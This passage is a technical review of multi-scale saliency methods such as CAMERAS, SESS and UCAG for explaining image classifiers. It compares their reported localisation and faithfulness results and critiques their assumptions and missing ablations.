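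Most of SEAM's advantage therefore came with the module, and the table doesn't show how much the penalty alone would increase the benefit of averaging. The 2019 paper comes closer to showing this, because its network, SSENet, used a similar penalty without the module. Wang and colleagues report that averaging over sizes improved SSENet's maps further, and that with averaging the score rose from 47.3 per cent for the ordinary network to 49.8 per cent for SSENet. This fits the idea that consistency helps averaging, though the effect is modest.

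Training the network on a wider range of image sizes did not have the same effect. When Wang and colleagues extended the ordinary network's training range from 448–768 pixels to 224–768 pixels, its score fell to 46.72. A classifier can learn to recognize a dog at any size without learning to highlight the same part of it each time, because its training objective depends only on the class it predicts.

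The pixel correlation module also makes SEAM's maps harder to use as explanations. SEAM computes the class score from the map before the module changes it, and the training procedure keeps the module's gradients out of the main network. The revised map fits the object better, but it no longer divides the class score among grid cells as an original CAM does.

### Later measurements

Yoon, Kweon and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with the same four sizes in *Exploring Pixel-level Self-supervision for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*. They trained their own ordinary network and a new network with extra objectives, and compared both with the SEAM figures. The table gives mIoU in per cent, and the second column shows the mean and standard deviation over the four single sizes.

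| Network | Single sizes | Best single size | Four averaged | Gain over best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.0 ± 3.4 | 49.0 | 48.4 | −0.6 |
| SEAM | 50.7 ± 1.2 | 52.3 | 55.4 | +3.1 |
| Yoon and colleagues | 61.2 ± 1.1 | 62.8 | 63.7 | +0.9 |

The ordinary network again gained nothing over its best size. The networks in the other two rows vary almost equally little in quality across sizes, yet averaging helped SEAM more than three times as much as the other. Consistent quality across sizes is evidently not enough to predict the gain.

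Yoon and colleagues' training method suggests a reason. A second copy of the network, whose weights slowly follow those of the first, produces maps at scale factors of 0.5, 1 and 2. The training procedure averages these maps, giving more weight to those that differ most from the map under training, and trains the first network to reproduce this average at each size. A single map from the trained network therefore already contains much of what averaging would add.

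Their comparisons of simpler versions support this. Training the network to match a plain average at the original size alone raised the score from 48.4 to 51.0 per cent, and training it to match at all three sizes raised it to 57.0. Weighting the maps by their dissimilarity raised it to 58.0. Using averaged maps as a training target raised the score far more than averaging the ordinary network's maps afterwards, but it also produced a different classifier, so none of these gains would be available to someone who has to explain an existing model.

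In one case, averaging clearly helped an ordinary classifier. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise acute strokes in brain scans and compared its maps with lesions marked by experts. The map at the original size reached an mIoU of 0.621, and the average over four sizes reached 0.652. If mIoU is the mean over lesion and background, and the background's IoU is about 0.99 because it fills nearly the whole scan, the lesion IoU rose from roughly 0.25 to 0.31. The averaged maps also picked out some scattered lesions that the single map missed.

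Liu and colleagues did not report the enlarged copies alone, so their result doesn't conflict with the finding that the best single size can match the average. The coarse grid may explain why the original size did poorly in their study. For scans of 256 by 256 pixels, the last grid of a standard ResNet-50 has 8 by 8 cells, and a small lesion may occupy less than one of them. The segmentation network of Wang and colleagues has a stride of 8 pixels, which gives about 62 cells across a photograph 500 pixels wide, so enlarging the image adds much less.

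### How CAMERAS combines sizes

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *CAMERAS*, brought several image sizes to the explanation of ordinary classifiers without any retraining. Their method works as follows:

1. Classify the original image, usually 224 by 224 pixels, and note the predicted class.
2. Enlarge the image in seven steps, up to about 1,000 pixels on a side.
3. Discard every size at which the classifier predicts a different class.
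4. At each remaining size, record the responses of the last convolutional layer and the derivatives of the class score with respect to those responses. Stretch both to the original image size by bilinear interpolation.
5. Average the responses over the sizes, and separately average the derivatives.
6. Multiply the two averages element by element, add up the channels, set negative values to zero and rescale the map to run from 0 to 1.

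In symbols, with T remaining sizes and U for the stretching step,

F̄ₖ = (1/T) Σₜ U(fₖ,ₜ)

W̄ₖ = (1/T) Σₜ U(∂S/∂fₖ,ₜ)

M = ReLU( Σₖ W̄ₖ ⊙ F̄ₖ )

where fₖ,ₜ is the response of channel k at size t and ⊙ is multiplication element by element.

The third step is a sensible precaution, but it means the final map describes only the sizes at which the predicted class stays the same. If the class changes at every enlargement, only the original map is left.

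The fifth step differs from ordinary averaging because the product of two averages generally isn't the average of the products. Suppose one channel has a derivative of 2 and a response of 0 at some pixel on one copy, and a derivative of 0 and a response of 3 on another. The pixel's score is 0 on each copy. But the averages are 1 and 1.5, and CAMERAS multiplies them to get a score of 1.5. The combined map can therefore mark a place that contributes nothing on any single copy.

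CAMERAS also doesn't use Grad-CAM's single weight for each channel. Jalwana and colleagues argue that such a weight loses useful detail, because some positions in a channel can matter more than others. But they consider it harmful to use a separate derivative for each position at only one image size, because derivatives react strongly to small changes in the responses. Averaging the derivatives over several sizes is meant to make them more stable. If this is right, CAMERAS needs several sizes for its weighting to work.

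This argument hardly applies to ResNet-50, however. The network averages its last grid over all positions and then takes a weighted sum, so the derivative of the class score with respect to channel k is wₖ/Z at each of the Z positions. Grad-CAM therefore loses no spatial detail by averaging these derivatives, and using the separate derivatives instead changes nothing, provided that the method reads the grid immediately before the network's final averaging.

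The rest of the CAMERAS formula then simplifies too. Since the derivative at size t is wₖ/Zₜ, its average over sizes is wₖ multiplied by a constant c, and

M = c · ReLU( Σₖ wₖ F̄ₖ )

This is the plain average of CAMs that segmentation researchers use, with negative values set to zero. The case above, in which two empty maps produce a score, cannot arise here because the derivative never drops to zero on only one copy. It can arise in VGG16, an older classifier that passes its last grid through several fully connected layers, whose weights differ by position.

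### The pointing game results

Jalwana and colleagues tested CAMERAS with the pointing game on PASCAL VOC 2007 and on COCO, a larger collection of everyday scenes. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on all images, then on a subset of difficult ones.

| Images and network | Centre of the image | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | CAMERAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, VGG16 | 69.6 / 42.4 | 76.3 / 56.9 | 86.6 / 74.0 | 86.2 / 76.2 |
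| VOC, ResNet-50 | 69.6 / 42.4 | 72.3 / 56.8 | 90.4 / 82.3 | 94.2 / 88.8 |
| COCO, VGG16 | 27.8 / 19.5 | 37.7 / 31.4 | 54.2 / 49.0 | 55.4 / 50.7 |
| COCO, ResNet-50 | 27.8 / 19.5 | 35.0 / 29.4 | 57.3 / 52.3 | 69.9 / 66.4 |

CAMERAS beats Grad-CAM by a large margin, 12.6 points, for ResNet-50 on COCO. With VGG16 it has almost no advantage. It is 0.4 points worse on VOC and 1.2 points better on COCO, although it does somewhat better on the difficult images in both datasets.

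This pattern suggests that the element-by-element weighting, which Jalwana and colleagues present as a main strength of CAMERAS, contributed little. For a standard ResNet-50, the two methods weight the last grid in the same way, so the improvement must come from the extra image sizes. For VGG16, the weighting differs, and the improvement nearly disappears. This inference assumes that the networks in the test kept the standard final layers.

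They attribute the smaller gain for VGG16 to its weaker performance as a classifier, but its grid could equally be responsible. For a 224-pixel image, the last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 cells in VGG16 and 7 by 7 in ResNet-50, so VGG16's map is already finer before the image is enlarged.

The spacing of the grid could also explain the difference between the two collections. Pointing at the centre of the image succeeds 69.6 per cent of the time on VOC but only 27.8 per cent on COCO, which suggests that labelled objects in COCO are smaller or farther from the centre. A small object is easy to miss when each cell spans 32 pixels. When the image is resized to 1,000 pixels a side, the cells are only about 7 original pixels apart.

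A finer grid can improve the position of the peak even if the model's prediction depends on the same evidence as before. This helps someone who needs to locate that evidence in the image. But the pointing game tests only localisation, so a better score does not establish that the map describes the model more accurately.

### The tests of faithfulness

To assess the whole map, Jalwana and colleagues devised two scores that involve the classifier. Both multiply the image by the map or by its complement and record the probability P of the true class:

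positive map density = P(x ⊙ M) / mean(M)

negative map density = P(x ⊙ (1 − M)) / mean(1 − M)

Positive density is high when the classifier's confidence stays high with only a small part of the image left bright, and negative density is low when confidence falls after the important part is darkened. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet, CAMERAS scored 3.20 on positive density against 2.33 for Grad-CAM, and 0.81 on negative density against 0.86. The differences were similar for two other classifiers, DenseNet and Inception.

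Both scores divide by the size of the map, so they mix the classifier's response with the map's compactness. Suppose a map with a mean value of 0.25 leaves the classifier with a probability of 0.60, giving a positive density of 2.4. A tighter map with a mean of 0.15 and a probability of only 0.48 scores 3.2, although it preserves less of what the classifier needs. The negative score has the same weakness. If the probability stays at 0.69 while the mean of 1 − M rises from 0.80 to 0.85, the score improves from 0.86 to 0.81. CAMERAS may well retain more confidence for a given area, but showing this would require separate figures for probability and area.

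*CAMERAS* (2021) defends the positive density measure in its supplement by gradually blending a CAMERAS map into a Grad-CAM map. Positive density fell steadily as the map spread, while the pointing game result stayed the same. The test confirms that the measure responds to spread, which its formula already implies, but it can't show whether the pixels in the wider map were irrelevant to the model.

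CAMERAS also passes the randomisation check of Adebayo and colleagues. Its map for a ResNet changed as soon as Jalwana and colleagues randomised the output layer. Grad-CAM passes too, and CAMERAS uses the same kinds of signal from the same layer, so the result gives no reason to prefer either method.

In the supplement, Jalwana and colleagues also test the maps with adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly so that the classifier misclassifies it. They attack an image, then restore its original pixels in order of their importance in the map. If the map ranks the pixels correctly, the classifier should recover quickly. In their example images, it recovered faster with CAMERAS than with Grad-CAM.

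However, the attack gives CAMERAS an advantage. It is the CAMERAS paper's own modification of a standard attack, and it penalises changes outside the regions that CAMERAS marks. The damage is therefore concentrated where CAMERAS has high values, so restoring the pixels with the highest values first removes it quickly. An attack made without any saliency map would be a fairer test.

The modified attack kept a ResNet-50's confidence in the wrong class at 99.99 per cent on the ImageNet validation images while reducing the average size of the alteration by 56.5 per cent. This is some evidence of faithfulness, because it shows that altering the marked regions is enough to change the prediction. But the reduction was measured against the standard attack, which has no penalty, and penalising changes over most of the image would tend to make the alteration smaller whichever map was used. Running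 the same attack with Grad-CAM maps would have shown how much CAMERAS contributed.

One photograph bears more directly on faithfulness. Earlier work that hid parts of images had found that Inception linked the label "chocolate sauce" to the spoon in the photograph instead of the sauce in the cup. The CAMERAS map also highlighted the spoon, matching the model's mistake, whereas a map that simply favoured the named object would have highlighted the sauce. This is one example, but a collection of known mistakes like it would make a useful test.

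### The theoretical argument

Jalwana and colleagues also offer a short theoretical case for using several sizes. They assume that there is a true high-resolution map X, and that stretching a finer grid gives a closer approximation to it than stretching a coarser one. From this they derive

mean over sizes of ‖X − X̃ₜ‖ ≤ ‖X − X̃₀‖

where X̃ₜ is the stretched map from size t and X̃₀ is the one from the coarsest grid. They conclude that CAMERAS must be at least as accurate as the same method at the original size, and that it improves steadily as the inputs grow.

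The inequality is true under the paper's assumptions but gives little information, because the average of any set of numbers never exceeds the largest. It bounds the average of the individual maps' errors. By the triangle inequality, the error of the averaged map is at most that average, so the same bound applies to it. Neither result shows how the averaged map compares with the finest one.

Suppose the true value at a pixel is 10 and the maps from three sizes, from coarse to fine, give 6, 8 and 9.5. Their average is about 7.8, which is more accurate than the coarsest map's value but less accurate than the finest map's. If larger inputs were always more accurate, it would be better to use only the largest. Averaging helps when the maps err in opposite directions, say 9 and 11, but the theory doesn't cover the direction of errors.

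The assumption that there is a single true map is a bigger problem. The maps at 224 and 1,000 pixels describe the classifier's behaviour on two different inputs, so they may differ even if both are exact.

The segmentation results also contradict the claim of steady improvement, at least for overlap with objects. In both tests of an ordinary network, the score rose up to a scale factor of 1.5 and fell at 2. CAMERAS enlarges a 224-pixel image more than fourfold, and Jalwana and colleagues report that its performance roughly kept rising up to about 1,000 pixels. But a map that shrinks to the most distinctive part of an object could keep doing well in the pointing game while overlapping less with the whole object.

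### The missing ablation

Neither the CAMERAS paper nor its supplement includes the natural ablations, which are experiments that remove one component of the method at a time. One would use CAMERAS's weighting at the original size only, another would average Grad-CAM maps over the seven sizes, and a third would compute one map at 1,000 pixels.

In the supplement, varying the number of steps between 5 and 10 while keeping the largest size at 1,000 pixels changed the maps by 7 to 15 per cent on average, relative to their overall magnitude. The maps are therefore fairly stable across different spacings of the sizes, but this test doesn't show whether the smaller sizes contribute anything. The supplement also reports that CAMERAS took 0.44 seconds per image with a ResNet, compared with 0.07 for Grad-CAM and 26.4 for RISE.

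More recent work supplies part of the missing comparison. HiResCAM (2020) multiplies responses and derivatives element by element at a single size, which Jalwana and colleagues considered harmful. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) compared their method with eight existing ones on brain scans and VOC photographs, and HiResCAM was the strongest of the eight. Using a separate derivative for each element evidently can work without averaging over sizes.

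Their explanation of Grad-CAM's weakness also supports the point about ResNet-50. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives over the grid, which amounts to assuming that they are the same at every position, and it loses accuracy to the extent that they vary. They don't vary in a network that, like ResNet-50, ends by averaging its last grid.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues combine network layers instead of image sizes, but their argument about small objects applies to both. A map cannot show detail finer than one grid cell, so its precision depends on how many cells the object occupies. They estimate that a finer grid helps once the object covers fewer than about four cells. In their experiments, adding finer layers raised pointing game accuracy by 21 points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest.

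A 50-by-50-pixel object covers about 2.4 cells of a ResNet-50 grid with a stride of 32. Doubling the image's width and height raises this to about 9.8 cells. A 150-by-150-pixel object already covers about 22 cells, so enlarging the image should do little to improve how accurately the map locates it.

### Recovering a finer map from transformed copies

Augmented Grad-CAM, which Morbidelli and colleagues introduced in 2020, treats the coarse grid as a problem of super-resolution, the reconstruction of one detailed image from several coarse ones. The method computes Grad-CAM maps for many transformed copies of the image and searches for a single fine map that would reproduce all of them if it went through the same transformations and then lost resolution:

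choose H to minimise Σₗ ‖ D Aₗ H − gₗ ‖² + penalty(H)

Here H is the fine map, Aₗ applies the transformation of copy l, D reduces the result to the size of the network's grid, and gₗ is the Grad-CAM map that the network produced. The penalty determines which fine map is chosen when several fit equally well.

Small shifts show why this can work. If the cells of a grid lie 32 pixels apart, moving the image by 16 pixels places the new cells halfway between the old ones, so the two coarse maps together sample the scene twice as finely in that direction. Averaging would blend the two sets of samples, whereas super-resolution estimates a fine map that could have produced both.

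Like the theory behind CAMERAS, the method assumes that all the copies are views of one underlying map. If the classifier responds differently to a transformed copy, the search treats the difference as spatial detail or noise. The penalty also biases the result, so if it favours smooth maps, some of the smoothness will come from the penalty.

Recent reviews raise similar concerns. Eshghi and colleagues classify Augmented Grad-CAM as a high-resolution method and warn that such methods can amplify noise when the map is only weakly tied to the class. Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, make the same criticism of a successor, Augmented Grad-CAM++. They also discuss Master-CAM, which uses a master map to guide how it merges CAMs from enlarged inputs. They note that noise in the master map can spread to the merged map and that weak features can be lost.

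## Enlarging the image and explaining it window by window

CAMERAS enlarges the whole image, so the classifier receives many more pixels than it did in training. SESS (Saliency Enhancing with Scaling and Sliding) instead cuts each enlarged copy into windows of the usual 224 by 224 pixels and explains each window separately. It changes only what goes into an attribution method and what happens to the maps afterwards, so it works with almost any method. In *SESS*, Tursun, Denman and colleagues (2022) combined it with Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Group-CAM, which resembles Score-CAM but masks the image with groups of channels instead of single ones.

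### The six steps of SESS

1. Resize the image to as many as 12 sizes, keeping its proportions. The shorter side measures 224 pixels in the smallest copy, grows by 64 pixels at a time and reaches 928.
2. Cut each copy into windows of 224 by 224 pixels. By default the windows lie side by side and overlap only where the last one would run over the edge.
3. Run the classifier on all the windows and discard those with the lowest scores for the class in question. The user sets the share to discard.
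4. Compute an attribution map for each remaining window and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.
5. Put each map back in its place, resize everything to match the original image, and merge the maps, giving more weight to windows with higher class scores.
6. Blur the result with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its surroundings, to hide the seams between windows.

A square image at all 12 sizes yields 122 windows, one at the smallest size and 25 at the largest. At the largest size, each window covers about 6 per cent of the image, and neighbouring cells in ResNet-50's last grid are less than 8 pixels apart in the original image.

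The fixed window keeps that grid at 7 by 7 cells, which avoids the changes in channel averages that a grid of unusual size causes, but it doesn't keep objects at their usual size. A dog 100 pixels long in a 224-pixel original is more than 400 pixels long in the largest copy, so a window there may show only fur.

### Weighting windows by their class scores

The weights in step 5 restore the differences in strength between windows that the rescaling in step 4 removes. If Sₙ is the class score of window n and Mₙ is its map, the merged map is

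L(i, j) = Σₙ Sₙ Mₙ(i, j) / C(i, j)

where C(i, j) is the number of windows for which the product Sₙ Mₙ(i, j) is above zero. Suppose three windows cover one pixel:

| Window | Class score | Map value at the pixel | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Two products are above zero, so the merged value is (0.72 + 0.30) / 2, or 0.51. Dividing by all three windows would give 0.34.

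SESS ignores zeros when averaging because each map covers only its own window and counts as zero everywhere else. Including those zeros would darken any pixel that few windows cover. In the supplement's example pictures, the plain average left parts of the animals too faint, such as the areas near the tails of a snake and a cat.

But a zero inside a window is evidence that the pixel is unimportant. Window C contains the pixel and its map gives it a value of zero, yet SESS discards this value along with the empty area around the window. If the value in window C rose from 0 to 0.01, the divisor would change from 2 to 3 and the merged value would fall by a third, from 0.51 to 0.34, even though the pixel had become slightly more important in that window. Grad-CAM sets all negative values to zero, so such zeros may be common. Dividing by the number of windows that cover each pixel would solve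 the problem.

Dividing by a count makes more sense than dividing by the sum of the scores. If the only window covering a pixel has a score of 0.2 and its map peaks there, SESS gives the pixel 0.2, while an ordinary weighted average would give it the map's full value of 1. In Tursun and colleagues' example pictures, leaving out the score weights made the maps highlight more of the background.

For raw input gradients, we can work out what a score-weighted sum explains. A score multiplied by its own gradient is the gradient of half the squared score, so

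Σₙ Sₙ ∇Sₙ = ∇ ( ½ Σₙ Sₙ² )

The sum therefore describes a model that classifies each window separately and adds up the squared scores, so confident windows dominate. This model, like the averaged classifier behind an unweighted combination, is not the model that classified the whole image. SESS also departs from this formula, because it rescales each map and divides different pixels by different counts.

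### Results on insertion and deletion

Tursun and colleagues tested SESS on 5,000 random ImageNet photographs, using ten sizes and discarding 90 per cent of the windows. The scores are areas under the curve multiplied by 100.

| Method and network | Insertion alone | Insertion with SESS | Deletion alone | Deletion with SESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | 68.1 | 68.6 | 12.1 | 11.3 |
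| Grad-CAM, VGG16 | 60.6 | 60.3 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| Guided Backpropagation, ResNet-50 | 47.8 | 53.0 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| Guided Backpropagation, VGG16 | 38.8 | 44.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Group-CAM, ResNet-50 | 68.2 | 68.8 | 12.1 | 11.3 |
| Group-CAM, VGG16 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 8.8 | 8.1 |

With SESS, Grad-CAM and Group-CAM improve by only 0.7 to 1.0 points on deletion and hardly change on insertion. Guided Backpropagation gains more than 5 points on insertion but gets slightly worse on deletion. A better ranking of the pixels should have improved both scores. Merging scattered pixels into patches could explain the mixed result, because a restored patch gives the classifier a recognisable shape sooner than scattered pixels do.

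Tursun and colleagues left the final blur out of all their measurements to save time and keep the comparison fair. But their example pictures use all 12 sizes, keep every window and include the blur, so the clean maps they show are not the ones that were scored.

In a further test on 2,000 images, the scores improved as Tursun and colleagues added sizes, but the gains began to level off at five sizes and had stopped by ten. Each added size was also larger than the last, with five sizes reaching 480 pixels and ten reaching 800, so we can't tell from this test how many sizes a combination needs. The gains may have stopped because enlarging the image beyond about twice its size brings little benefit, however many sizes lie in between.

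Discarding windows makes the saliency maps less accurate. The insertion score fell steadily as the filter became stricter, while the deletion score stayed about the same until the filter removed 60 per cent of the windows and then worsened sharply. Tursun and colleagues recommend removing half. In their main tests they removed 90 per cent or more, so SESS can probably do better than the table shows.

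A stricter filter makes SESS faster. On an NVIDIA T4 graphics processor, Grad-CAM alone took 0.03 seconds per image, while SESS with 12 sizes and no filter took 3.96 seconds. Removing half the windows reduced this to 2.36 seconds, and removing 99 per cent reduced it to 0.70. The time can't fall much further, because the classifier has to score every window before the filter discards any. SESS with Grad-CAM was still much faster than RISE, which took 38.25 seconds.

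### The gain in localisation

SESS had a much larger effect in the pointing game. The table shows the percentage accuracy for ResNet-50 on all images and then on the difficult ones, in which the object fills less than a quarter of the image and there are other distracting things in view.

| Method | VOC alone | VOC with SESS | COCO alone | COCO with SESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 90.4 / 82.3 | 93.0 / 86.1 | 57.3 / 52.3 | 67.0 / 63.2 |
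| Guided Backpropagation | 77.2 / 59.4 | 86.0 / 75.7 | 42.1 / 35.3 | 44.0 / 39.4 |
| Group-CAM | 84.2 / 71.0 | 92.4 / 85.3 | 48.6 / 42.4 | 66.2 / 62.3 |

Across these results and the matching ones for VGG16, SESS added an average of 7.3 points on all images and 10.8 on the difficult ones.

Tursun and colleagues argue that SESS works better on small objects, and the larger gain on difficult images supports this. An object 50 pixels across at the original size covers about 31 grid cells in the 800-pixel copy, instead of 2.4, and fills most of a window. They also report that Grad-CAM often misses some objects when an image contains several of the same class, and argue that separate windows give each object its own map.

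The evidence for repeated objects is weaker, consisting of example pictures that Tursun and colleagues chose as challenging cases. The pointing game can't confirm it, because a peak on any one of the objects counts as a hit.

Marking every object can also make a map less faithful. Suppose a photograph shows a large dog in front and a small one far behind, and the classifier's "dog" score depends entirely on the large one. An enlarged window around the small dog may still score highly, in which case SESS will highlight both dogs, even though painting out the small one would not change the original score.

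### Choosing windows as a search for the object

For the pointing game, Tursun and colleagues discarded 99 per cent of the windows. Ten sizes of a square image give 81 windows at the default spacing, or 190 if neighbouring windows overlap by half, so only the one or two that the classifier scored highest remain to be merged. The peak of the final map is therefore the peak within those windows.

Selecting regions by class score can locate objects even without attribution maps. Bency, Kwon and colleagues (2016) did this with ordinary classifiers in *Weakly Supervised Localization using Deep Feature Maps*. They started from the whole image, scored slightly smaller regions inside it, kept the eight best, and repeated this for ten levels. They then added up the scores of the chosen regions at each pixel to make a heatmap. This resembles the merging step of SESS, with each window's map replaced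 by a constant value.

With this search, Bency and colleagues reached a mean average precision of 49.2 on COCO, compared with 41.2 for an earlier method that had a better classifier. This measure runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a method's most confident predictions fall inside the right boxes. They also observed that a classifier tends to score a region higher when the object is near the region's centre. The highest-scoring window for a class is therefore likely to have the object near its middle, even before an attribution method is applied.

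In *Fast Object Localization Using a CNN Feature Map Based Multi-Scale Search*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2016) also located objects by scoring windows of different shapes and sizes. But they trained their network with hand-drawn boxes, so their result is weaker evidence of what an ordinary classifier can do.

Marking the centre of the highest-scoring window, without using the attribution map, would show how much of the gain in the pointing game comes from the search. The SESS paper doesn't include this control, but the results for Guided Backpropagation suggest that the map inside the window matters too. On COCO, the filter chose windows by the same scores for both methods, but accuracy rose by only 1.9 points for Guided Backpropagation, compared with 9.7 for Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation mostly traces outlines, so it may mark the wrong object even in a well-chosen window.

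The search also makes it harder to interpret the randomisation check of Adebayo and colleagues, which Guided Backpropagation fails. With SESS added, randomising the weights would change the window scores and therefore which windows are kept. The combined map could then change enough to pass the check, even if the map within each window remained as insensitive to the weights as before.

### What cropping removes

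Each window's map explains the classifier's answer to a crop, which can differ from its answer to the whole image. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tried 324 versions of each ImageNet photograph, combining 36 sizes with nine positions. A ResNet-50 classified 75.75 per cent of the photographs correctly from the standard central crop, and 96.78 per cent correctly in at least one of the 324 versions. Random guessing with as many attempts would reach only 32.4 per cent. So for at least a fifth of the photographs, the classifier gets the class wrong in the standard crop but right in some other version.

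When a classifier fails to recognise a cow in the full image, SESS favours the windows in which the classifier does recognise it. The resulting map shows where evidence for "cow" was available, but not why the classifier missed it.

In the same paper, Taesiri and colleagues propose that a classifier effectively zooms in on the most distinctive region and ignores the rest. This would support SESS, because a good crop would then preserve everything the decision depends on, and a map of the crop would fairly explain the decision on the whole image. But their main result shows only that a suitable crop contains enough information for a correct answer, not that the classifier uses just that region when it is given the whole image. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, has trouble identifying an object in a tight crop and needs some background around it.

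Experiments with backgrounds show how much ordinary classifiers rely on context. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and placed them on plain or random backgrounds. Accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 percentage points. When they erased the objects and filled the gaps with plausible scenery, six representative models still predicted the missing object's class, out of 1,000 possible classes, 13.3 per cent of the time.

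Scoring windows separately can miss this kind of support, because context may affect the score only in combination with the object. Suppose a classifier gives "boat" a score of 0.9 for a whole photograph, 0.5 for the hull alone and 0.1 for the water alone. Removing the water lowers the score by 0.4 and removing the hull lowers it by 0.8, which makes the hull twice as important. But separate windows on the hull and the water would have weights of 0.5 and 0.1, making the hull five times as important. A strict filter would remove the water from the map entirely.

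Removing context also has a different effect from hiding the evidence. *Evidence-Aligned Multimodal On-Policy Self-Distillation for Fine-Grained Visual Understanding* (2026) concerns models that answer questions about images in words. The experimenters measured how strongly each word or word fragment of an answer reacted when they cropped the image to the relevant region, and again when they masked that region instead. The two patterns differed by about 42 to 44 per cent, on a scale where 100 per cent means no overlap. Image classifiers may behave differently, but the comparison would be easy to repeat with them.

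Context can sometimes affect a window's score at least as much as the object does. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) trained four types of network on eight collections of agricultural photographs and tested them on patches that were mostly background. Accuracy fell for every collection, but by very different amounts. Where it fell only a little, the highest-scoring window may contain hardly any of the object. SESS would then correctly highlight background that the classifier relies on, but do badly in the pointing game.

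Even without cropping, Grad-CAM can understate the influence of context. In an example from *Lost in Context* (2024), Grad-CAM highlighted a sofa in an outdoor scene, although the surroundings had shifted a ResNet-50's predictions towards "lakeside" and "coast". Context's share of the attribution varied little with object size, so context matters for large objects as well as small ones.

A window's score also depends on exactly where its edges fall. In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) classified every square crop of several sizes from 500 ImageNet photographs, then looked for crops where a tiny change affected whether the answer was correct. For a ResNet, shrinking the crop by two pixels could do this for almost 2 per cent of crops that were 80 per cent as wide as the image's shorter side, and for almost 8 per cent of crops that were 20 per cent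 as wide. A window in SESS's largest copy is 24 per cent as wide as the image, so some weights probably depend on where the grid of windows happens to begin.

Overlapping windows should reduce this effect by averaging over several positions. The SESS supplement includes pictures for steps of 56, 112 and 224 pixels between windows, but describes them inconsistently. According to the main text, smaller steps give more accurate outlines, while according to the caption, larger steps give less spill around the object.

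### How UCAG differs from SESS

Unfold and Conquer Attribution Guidance (UCAG) uses heavily overlapping windows at a single enlargement. In *Towards Better Visualizing the Decision Basis of Networks*, Hong, Nam and colleagues (2023) assume that a region that contributes to a decision should remain important wherever the window's edges fall. The evidence on context and tiny shifts shows that this assumption often fails for single crops, but averaging many overlapping crops reduces the effect of each failure.

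UCAG "unfolds" an image into a six-by-six grid of 36 patches, each 55.5 per cent as wide and high as the image. For a 224-pixel image, each patch measures about 124 pixels and the next one starts about 20 pixels further on. The method enlarges each patch 2.6 times, to about 323 pixels, and computes a map for it. Each patch contains about 31 per cent of the scene, far more than a window in SESS's largest copies. If the patches are evenly spaced from edge to edge, all 36 include the middle of the image, but only one covers each corner.

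To merge the maps, UCAG weights each by the exponential of the class probability Pₚ for patch p, then divides by the number of patches c(i, j) that cover the pixel:

M(i, j) = ( 1 / c(i, j) ) Σₚ exp(Pₚ) Mₚ(i, j)

This avoids SESS's problem with zeros. If the three windows in the earlier example were UCAG patches, the merged value would be 0.960. Raising the map value in window C from 0 to 0.01 would increase the merged value slightly, to 0.964.

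The exponential narrows the relative gap between confident and unconfident patches, although Hong and colleagues use it to widen the gap. A patch with a probability of 0.9 has only about 2.2 times the weight of a patch with 0.1, whereas it would have nine times the weight if the weights were the probabilities themselves. Even a patch with a probability of 0 has a weight of 1, and the maximum is 2.72. UCAG therefore depends much less than SESS on selecting windows by score. It also leaves the maps at their original strength, so a patch with little evidence will usually contribute little anyway.

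### UCAG's results

Hong and colleagues tested UCAG on ImageNet with Grad-CAM and two variants of it, Grad-CAM++ and WGradCAM, on three networks. These are the Grad-CAM results:

| Network | Deletion alone | Deletion with UCAG | Insertion alone | Insertion with UCAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 53.9 | 53.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 10.6 | 8.9 | 48.1 | 49.0 |
| Inception-v3 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 52.8 | 53.4 |

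Deletion scores improved in all nine combinations of method and network, by 1.0 to 2.9 points. Insertion scores improved in six, stayed the same in one and fell slightly in two. SESS with Grad-CAM showed a similar pattern, but with smaller gains on deletion. Different test settings may explain some of the difference, since Grad-CAM alone scored 68.1 on insertion in the SESS tests and 53.9 here.

Hong and colleagues also enlarged whole images from 224 to as much as 1,120 pixels and computed a single Grad-CAM map at each size, a comparison that the CAMERAS paper lacks. Deletion scores improved as the images grew, but insertion scores got worse. With a finer grid alone, the map thus seems to pick out the most decisive pixels better but miss other useful ones. UCAG kept most of the insertion score, so explaining overlapping patches has some benefit beyond enlargement alone.

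UCAG reached a positive map density of 3.89 for ResNet-50, compared with 3.20 for CAMERAS. This score, from the CAMERAS paper, combines confidence with compactness. UCAG only matched CAMERAS on the negative version, at 0.81. Its maps were also more concentrated in an energy-based pointing game, which measures the share of the map's total value that falls inside the labelled box. That share rose from 27.5 to 42.7 per cent for ResNet-50 on COCO.

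UCAG also works with methods that pass a class score back through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels. Hong and colleagues compared maps from seven methods, mostly of this kind, with object outlines on ImageNet. UCAG raised mean average precision for all seven on ResNet-50 and for five of them on VGG.

The method requires a lot of computation because its 36 enlarged patches contain about 75 times as many pixels as the original input. A whole image of 1,120 by 1,120 pixels contains 25 times as many. Hong and colleagues describe the patches as more efficient than raising the resolution, but the pixel counts don't support this for any size they tested.

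In the ordinary pointing game, UCAG does about as well as SESS or better. The table shows accuracy on all images, with both methods built on Grad-CAM. The last CAMERAS figure is the one Hong and colleagues list, which is 0.3 points lower than the figure in the CAMERAS paper.

| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
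| CAMERAS | 86.2 | 94.2 | 55.4 | 69.6 |
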